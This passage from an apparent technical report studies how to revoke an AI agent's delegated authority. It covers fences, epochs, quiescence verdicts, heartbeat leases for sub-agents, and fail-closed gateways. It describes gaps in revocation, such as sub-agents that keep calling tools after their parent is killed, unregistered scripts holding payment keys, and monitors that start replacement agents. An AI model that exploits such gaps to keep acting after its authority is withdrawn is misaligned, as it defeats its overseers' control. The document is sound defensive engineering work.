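| | Concurrency 32 | Concurrency 128 |
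|---|---|---|
| Writes per second, waiting for old writes only | −4.2% | −11.8% |
| Writes per second, complete fence | −18.9% | −15.0% |
| Delay, waiting for old writes only | +10.4 ms | +36.5 ms |
| Delay, complete fence | +89.1 ms | +2.3 ms |

At the higher load, the complete fence's effect on throughput in individual runs ranged from a 42.4% loss to a 23.4% gain, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Median throughput fell from about 10,300 records a second to about 8,300, which a shop with a few refunds a minute wouldn't notice. When the brokers' evidence was up to date, the fence usually reported success about 19 milliseconds after Kafka reported the deletion.

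The result applies to one account writing to one topic (a named stream of records), with a fixed set of brokers and one kind of write, outside any transaction. The tests didn't include network partitions or adding brokers. The prototype is 644 lines long and attaches to Kafka from outside, so a company would have to maintain that attachment through Kafka's upgrades.

### When the analysis itself stops too early

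Santos-Grueiro also wrote EffectBound, a program that checks whether an interface gives enough control for a truthful report. An analyst describes the provider's behaviour, the shop's policy and the work that must finish, with evidence for each. EffectBound then returns a strategy that always works, a proof that no such strategy exists, or "unsupported" if the evidence is incomplete. For the GitHub tool, it returned a proof that no such strategy exists.

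An audit of eight operations tested whether the program abstains when evidence is missing. It did, returning "unsupported" for seven of them. This suggests how much an analyst has to find out about a provider before getting an answer, but it isn't an estimate of how often the method would be usable.

A proof checker verified the 17 published results, but it can't detect a route that the analyst left out, as happened with Kafka. Pausing a request between the check and the write exposed that omission, so such tests are needed even where a proof exists. One person wrote both the descriptions and the tests. Santos-Grueiro reported the GitHub, NATS and Kafka findings privately, without alleging that any of these systems had violated its guarantees. Discussions with GitHub and Kafka were still open when the paper was submitted.

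### Stopping old work at several providers

Effect Fence covers one route in one system. But the refund agent's old work may be in the shop's queue and at the payment and delivery companies, and it can move between them while engineers are checking. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this situation.

1. The control plane raises the epoch for the withdrawn grant, say from 7 to 8. In the same update it freezes two lists, one of every provider and route that the old authority could use and one of the messages already sent under epoch 7.
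2. It stops issuing authority under epoch 7. Nobody can delegate that authority further or widen it.
3. It identifies all carriers that rely on the withdrawn grant. Work with another sufficient source of authority can continue if the control plane rebinds it.
4. Each provider installs a fence and refuses any request under epoch 7 that comes after it.
5. Each provider reports what became of the work it had, and of each message it sent or received.
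6. A verifier compares the reports and returns a verdict.

The epoch change and the fences can't all happen at the same instant. Suppose the epoch changes at 10:00:00, and the payment company accepts an £80 refund at 10:00:03 and sets its fence at 10:00:05. The refund counts as accepted before the fence, even though it came after the epoch change. The payment company decides this from the order of events in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the shop's. It must then issue a receipt that names the refund and confirm that nothing more can follow from it.

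The customer may therefore get the £80 the next day, after the protocol has correctly reported success. If the refund was wrong, it has to be reversed separately. Zhu and Wang's verdict concerns new acceptances under the old authority and doesn't guarantee that earlier ones are undone.

*Matoi* (2026) tested a similar division with real requests to GitHub, where each piece of work consisted of two comments. In two runs, the revocation came after the first comment. That comment stayed, and the program refused to send the second. In two other runs, the test suppressed the confirmation of the first comment. The program looked on GitHub, found the comment and didn't send it again.

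### Two empty queues and one message

Zhu and Wang's example of two providers with truthful reports shows why step 5 includes messages. In the shop, it could go like this.

1. At 09:59:59 the shop's claims service sends message m-17 to the delivery company, ordering £60 in compensation.
2. At 10:00:00 the control plane raises the epoch and puts m-17 on the frozen list.
3. At 10:00:01 the claims service reports that it has nothing left to send.
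4. At 10:00:02 the delivery company reports that it has nothing waiting.
5. At 10:00:03 m-17 arrives, and the delivery company's agent pays the £60.
6. At 10:00:05 the delivery company installs its fence.

A program that checked only whether both queues were empty would have marked the work as finished at 10:00:02, one second before the payment. More frequent reports would shorten the gap, but a message could still be in transit while both queues were empty.

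Zhu and Wang require every message to have a unique identifier and exactly one final outcome. The receiver may accept it, refuse it at the fence, or let it lapse under a deadline that the system enforces. The verifier then checks this condition:

messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome

At 10:00:02 the condition fails because m-17 is on the frozen list and nobody has recorded an outcome for it. The condition holds once the delivery company records that it accepted m-17. Acceptance turns the message into a claim at the delivery company, which the company must also account for, here with a receipt for the £60.

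The comparison uses identifiers rather than totals, because the totals would still agree if m-17 went missing and an unexpected m-18 turned up.

### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed provider has reported and installed its fence, all old work has ended, been accounted for or moved to other authority, and every message has an outcome |
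| Not quiescent | Reliable evidence shows that old work is still live, that a message is still in transit, or that a provider accepted a request after its fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and there is no proof of live work |

Proof of live work takes priority over missing evidence, so if the payment company still has an open refund and the delivery company doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent". Time alone never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". The order in which reports arrive and the number of copies don't affect the verdict, but if one provider signs two contradictory versions of the same report, the verifier can't choose between them.

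A "quiescent" verdict applies only to the withdrawn authority, so work under other authority can continue. The verdict also does not determine what a repaired refund agent may do, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats as a separate decision. In its design, a protocol such as Zhu and Wang's retires the old agent's carriers, and another protocol divides authority between the old version of the software and its successors.

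### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang tested the rules with a program on one machine. A separate worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the effect anyway. The effect was only an entry in a local record, and a protected check could accept or reject it.

| What the controller did | Runs | The late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
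| Cancelled it and raised the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, raised the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

In all of these runs, the worker had scheduled the effect before the controller intervened. Raising the epoch stopped new authority from being issued but didn't stop work that was already scheduled, so the runs without a fence isolate the fence's contribution.

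All 17 cases in the suite ended as expected. Besides the seven in the table, they included a missing fence, a message in transit and two refunds that a provider accepted before its fence. Of the eleven cases that needed a verdict, six were quiescent, three were not quiescent and two were indeterminate. A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and resealed with matching digests.

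The same two people wrote the program, the checker and the expected outcomes. Agreement among the three protects well against programming mistakes, but less well against a shared misunderstanding of how providers behave. The suite shows that the rules work as designed on a small scale, but not whether a provider can follow them, because no real MCP server, A2A agent or payment company took part.

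### Routes that nobody registered

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. Two more assumptions concern whether it ever returns that verdict. Several of the nine are ordinary engineering requirements, such as unforgeable signatures and records that survive a crash. The hardest to meet requires the frozen list to cover every provider, route and kind of message through which the old authority could be used.

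Suppose an engineer copied the payment company's key into a script for month-end corrections, and the refund agent can start that script. If the script isn't on the list, no fence or report covers it. The verifier would return "quiescent", but the script could still pay a refund that evening. The proof would still be correct, since it applies only to systems whose list is complete.

Santos-Grueiro's experience with Kafka suggests that this assumption is often doubtful. The analyst was studying a single route through one well-documented system, with the source code available, and still left the last step out of the model. A company has many more routes to list, and they change whenever somebody adds a tool.

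As with SoundGate, the assumption is safer if the network blocks all but one route to the payment company, because a forgotten script then fails instead of making a payment. Pausing a test refund at each stage, as Santos-Grueiro did, can reveal a step missing from the list.

### A provider that shows too little

Some providers can't support a "quiescent" verdict even when the list is complete. For example, the delivery company might offer only a cancel call, with no list of open work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipts. Zhu and Wang compare two situations that could exist after the company has confirmed a cancellation.

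- Nothing remains, and no compensation will go out.
- A delayed job remains and will pay £60 tomorrow.

The shop gets the same replies in both cases, so its records, like the stored events in Liu and colleagues' argument, can't show whether the work has ended. The verdict is therefore "indeterminate". Waiting until tomorrow wouldn't settle it, because the job might run the day after.

The shop also needs a safeguard from the delivery company, such as a fence that refuses claims under the old epoch, a complete list of open claims with a final receipt for each, or a deadline after which the company's system rejects old claims. The contract should include these measures because the shop can't add them during an emergency.

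Otherwise, the shop can try to gain control of the last point at which an action can still be prevented, for example by closing the account to which the delivery company charges compensation. The shop could then establish that no more money will leave that account under the old delegation, but not that the delivery company has stopped acting on that delegation.

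## What should happen when an instruction cannot be delivered?

A gateway, like a provider, can be out of reach when the support manager revokes refunds. Suppose a network fault separates gateway copy 2 from the control plane, while the refund agent and the payment company can still reach that copy. Resending the revocation more often won't help. As Liu and colleagues point out, when messages can be delayed without limit, no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway. Copy 2's next action depends on a rule installed before the fault.

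The usual rule is that authority ends when contact is lost. Under a lease, the control plane grants authority for a short period and renews it with heartbeats, which here are regular signed messages. If the heartbeats stop, the lease runs out and the gateway refuses refunds. An expiring access token works in a similar way, but often lasts much longer. The gateway can also refuse calls once its copy of the policy data exceeds a maximum age.

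Each heartbeat should include the latest epoch of every delegation. Otherwise, heartbeats could arrive over a working connection while revocations fail on a broken one, and the gateway would keep renewing authority that the manager has withdrawn.

### How long authority outlasts contact

Suppose the control plane sends a heartbeat every h seconds, and the gateway refuses calls once k heartbeats in a row have failed to arrive. If the last one to arrive left at time s, the next k were due at s + h, s + 2h and so on up to s + kh, when authority lapses. Contact can't have broken before s, because that heartbeat got through. Therefore:

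longest authority after contact is lost = k × h + clock allowance

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and k = 3, authority lasts at most 30 seconds after the connection breaks, or 31 with a one-second clock allowance. If the connection breaks just before a heartbeat is due, authority lasts only about 20 seconds. The period starts when the connection breaks, not when the manager revokes authority, so if she revokes refunds 25 seconds after the break, at most 6 seconds remain.

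*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for computing clusters that uses the clock allowance to prevent two machines from holding the same authority. Each machine counts its lease from when it sent its heartbeat, not from when the renewal arrived, and subtracts a safety margin. It measures elapsed time with a clock that nobody can set back. The machine therefore gives up its authority before any coordinator treats the lease as expired.

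A shorter limit causes more needless stops, more traffic, or both. The table assumes that the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random and delivers the rest on time.

| Heartbeat every | Misses in a row that end authority | Longest authority, clock allowance aside | Needless stops per gateway | Heartbeats a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 30 seconds | One in about four months | 8,640 |
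| 10 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | About 86 a day | 8,640 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 6 seconds | One in about three weeks | 43,200 |
| 2 seconds | 5 | 10 seconds | Almost none | 43,200 |

A shop that wants a 10-second limit should therefore send heartbeats more often instead of tolerating fewer misses. But in practice, several heartbeats in a row are often lost together. If the connection fails for a minute, every setting in the table stops legitimate refunds.

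Heartbeats can also arrive slightly late, so it helps to set the limit between two due times. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay to the next. In ASP, any later message from the agent restores its status. The shop should restore the agent's authority only after the agent has fetched its current permissions, as after a freeze.

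### Heartbeats for sub-agents

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses heartbeats to stop sub-agents from outliving the authority of the agent that started them.

1. A parent agent gives each sub-agent a credential tied to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second slot and distributes it.
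3. The sub-agent presents its credential and the latest heartbeat with each call, and signs a random number from the gateway to show that the request is new.
4. The gateway checks the signatures with public keys and uses its own clock to confirm that the heartbeat is no more than three slots old.

The gateway can make these checks without an outside connection if it has already stored the parent's public key. When an operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and every sub-agent below it loses access without receiving a message.

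The limit in this design is 40 seconds rather than 30, because a heartbeat sent at the start of one slot stays valid until the end of the third slot after it. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In a test with the gateway's clock 30 seconds slow, access lasted 70 seconds. A variant that counts heartbeats instead of reading a clock has a stated limit of k × h, or 30 seconds, if heartbeats arrive in order. Its published rule compares only heartbeat numbers, so the gateway would also need a timer to expire an unused heartbeat.

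In one test, five workers running GPT-4o-mini were making tool calls when Deochake killed the agent that had started them. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20-second limit for that test. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeats shortened their access but didn't reduce their rate of calls. In another test, killing the top agent in a four-level hierarchy cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds.

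The paper's headline claim of a 90-fold improvement comes from comparing 40 seconds with a token's one-hour lifetime. Compared with the five-minute certificates the paper also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold. One person designed and tested the system on a single workstation, with one small model and simulated packet loss.

The simulations also show that a tighter limit makes the gateway deny more legitimate attempts. With 10% of heartbeats lost, it denied 0.15% of them when it accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when it accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old. These figures are rough, since the paper's own calculation for four losses in a row gives 0.01%. Heartbeats for 1,000 sub-agents use 16.4 kilobytes a second when sent every ten seconds, and 82 kilobytes a second when sent every two seconds.

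Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the needless denials to 0.01%, as did giving sub-agents three heartbeats in advance. But if the parent stops and the gateway can't learn that its key has changed, the three advance heartbeats may extend the sub-agents' access by another 30 seconds.

The chain of heartbeats should start at the control plane, so that an agent that loses contact can renew neither its own authority nor that of its sub-agents. If the chain starts at the refund agent instead, that agent can go on signing heartbeats for its sub-agents even when nobody can reach the node it runs on. If somebody steals a signing key, the gateways still need an instruction to stop accepting it.

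### What an expired lease leaves open

When a lease expires, the control plane may give the work to another worker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an expired lease doesn't show that the old worker has stopped. It may only have paused, and could resume just before making a payment. Reassigning the work should therefore raise the epoch, so that the gateway refuses the old worker's calls.

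A lease also limits only time, not the number of actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a sales agent that made 100 calls per time step. A 60-step lease allowed 6,000 calls after the revocation, while a rule requiring a new check after 50 calls allowed 50. The agent's speed was fixed, so all ten runs gave the same numbers, which follow from the simulation's settings and don't measure real agents. Still, a company whose agents work fast should limit both time and calls.

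### How old may a gateway's policy be?

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that checks every tool call against a signed grant of authority and refuses calls when its revocation data is older than a configured limit. Such a rule would eventually have stopped the gateways that never received the revocation in the earlier experiment with sixteen machines. The system was still being built when the paper appeared, and the paper reports no measurements.

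The gateway should measure the age of policy data from when the control plane signed it, not from when the gateway received it. Suppose a broker serves a copy that is already 50 seconds old and the gateway keeps it for another 60. If the gateway counts only those 60 seconds, it could act on a policy that is 110 seconds old.

Different actions can have different limits. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes three tiers, based on the riskiest permission the agent requests. The lowest tier allows checks against a revocation list that the registry must update within 15 minutes. The two higher tiers require a live check at every interaction, and the call is refused if the check fails. An operator may not choose a lower tier just to make the system faster.

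*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) lets the person who grants the authority require an online revocation check for it. A service that is offline must then refuse the request. This requirement is off by default, so the shop's software should turn it on automatically for payments instead of relying on the manager to remember. Both proposals are individual drafts from June 2026.

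### Ten ways to deliver or replace a revocation

Better delivery can reduce how often the gateway relies on these limits. Liu and colleagues compared ten mechanisms in simulations with 1,000 gateways and 30 sets of random conditions. They blocked the operator's delivery path to some gateways and set limits in advance on messages, data, refused legitimate work and other outcomes.

When 20% of deliveries were blocked, only two approaches met every requirement. In one, gateways polled a signed log every ten seconds. The other combined direct push with independent repair, which lets a gateway that misses a revocation get it from other gateways or from a log.

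| Deliveries blocked | Mechanism | Calls accepted after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway | Met the limit of 8.1 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.877 | 8.001 | Yes |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 | Yes |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.663 | 9.501 | No |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 | Yes |

Push with repair would still be the better choice for refunds at 50%, because three or four extra messages per gateway do far less harm than about 49 extra wrong refunds. The researchers had fixed the message limit beforehand and reported the failure instead of raising the limit. But the simulation left the repair route working, and a gateway that has lost every connection gets nothing from its neighbours, so it still needs a lease.

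Several mechanisms failed for reasons that might not matter to the shop. For example, the heartbeat model used 12 messages per gateway and gave no explicit notice or audit record of the revocation. Heartbeats end authority when messages stop arriving, so they can't provide that notice by themselves. Checking every call with a central service took 600 messages per gateway. If the gateways refused calls while that service was unreachable, a fifth of legitimate work was also lost. These results come from simplified models of the mechanisms, not tests of the products or protocols that inspired them.

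### Refusing or allowing actions during an outage

A gateway that can't retrieve the current policy can either fail closed, refusing actions, or fail open, allowing them. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, denies every action if its decision service crashes, times out or loses its connection. *Governed MCP* (2026) shows the drawback of failing closed. Every tool call must pass a model-based check, so if the checking engine fails, all tools on the system stop until it recovers.

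A payment should fail closed, because the shop may not get the money back, whereas a customer can usually wait a few minutes. The gateway should report why it refused, so that the retry job can distinguish a hold from a reject. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* defines separate refusal codes for a missing lease, an old epoch and a deliberate halt.

A read-only query can often continue for a while. If the agent is checking whether a parcel has left the warehouse, a policy up to 15 minutes old may be good enough. But a request to export every customer's address should fail closed, even though it only reads data, because nobody can recall the addresses once they are out.

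In a safety-critical service, refusing everything may be dangerous. Suppose an agent adjusts the ventilation in a hospital. When it loses contact, it should fail closed by making no further changes, while a simple controller maintains a safe airflow and alerts the staff.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots controlled by language models. It rejects ordinary actions when authorisation fails, but allows a few emergency actions that somebody approved beforehand, such as stopping movement, releasing dangerous force or calling a person. A separate policy limits when each one can be used. The paper also warns against letting the robot carry out an unchecked action just because the authorisation program has crashed.

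### When silence starts work

A missing heartbeat can also start new work. In the handoff example, the monitor launches a replacement when the refund agent's heartbeats stop. *Safe AI Evaluation*, published in November 2026, warns of such triggers. Its procedure is to disable them before the stop and have an independent program check afterwards for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

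The paper has no experiments, but automatic recovery is also common outside test environments. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart homes, the broker announces when an agent loses its connection. If an agent misses two heartbeats (60 seconds by default), a root agent marks it as unresponsive and may give its unfinished tasks to another agent.

If the network is down, the manager may be unable to reach the trigger in time to disable it. *HearthNet* guards against this by requiring a replacement to get a new lease under the current policy. Without one, the task waits for another attempt or for a person to review it. The shop could use the same rule, so that a monitor could start a replacement but not authorize it to pay refunds.

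### A drill that cuts each connection

The shop can run a drill to test whether these rules work together. It sets up two test agents that each refund one penny every second to an account the shop owns. One uses delegation T-1, which the engineers will revoke, and the other uses T-2, which should remain valid. The payment company's records show which refunds happened.

1. With every connection working, revoke T-1 and record the time until its last refund.
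2. Grant T-1 again, cut one connection and revoke T-1 immediately. Keep the connection down for two minutes. Record the time from the revocation to the last refund under T-1, and count the T-2 refunds that the shop wrongly stopped.
3. Restore the connection. Record how long T-2 takes to work normally again, and check that no queued refund under T-1 goes out late.
4. Repeat the test with a 15-second cut and no revocation. Refunds that depend only on heartbeats over that connection should continue.

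Cutting one connection at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The table uses the 31-second limit calculated above.

| Connection cut | Expected result | A fault the drill may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's console to control plane | T-1 continues until somebody revokes it by another route | The emergency account doesn't work |
| Control plane to broker | Both gateway copies refuse all refunds within 31 seconds, including T-2's | A gateway has a slow clock or no age limit |
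| Broker to gateway copy 2 | Copy 2 refuses all refunds within 31 seconds; copy 1 blocks T-1 and serves T-2 | T-2's calls don't move to copy 1 |
| Gateway to agent runtime | No refunds from either agent | An agent has another route to the payment company |
| Control plane to agent runtime | The gateway blocks T-1 even if its agent keeps asking | Enforcement depends on the runtime |
| Kubernetes control plane to the agent's node | The gateway refuses the old agent, and any replacement has no authority under T-1 | The replacement inherits the old permission |
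| Shop to delivery company | Test claims stop at the limit in the contract | The company's agent has no limit on old authority |

Leases don't help in the first row's case. The control plane is working but hasn't received the manager's instruction, so it keeps renewing T-1. She needs another way to reach it, such as the emergency account or a phone call to the engineer on duty.

The delivery company has to agree to the last test, which uses small claims paid to the shop's own account. The time measured in this test may be hours rather than seconds. The shop can use the measured times to decide how long to wait before people take over a revocation, and can repeat the drill whenever it changes a gateway, a heartbeat setting or a provider.
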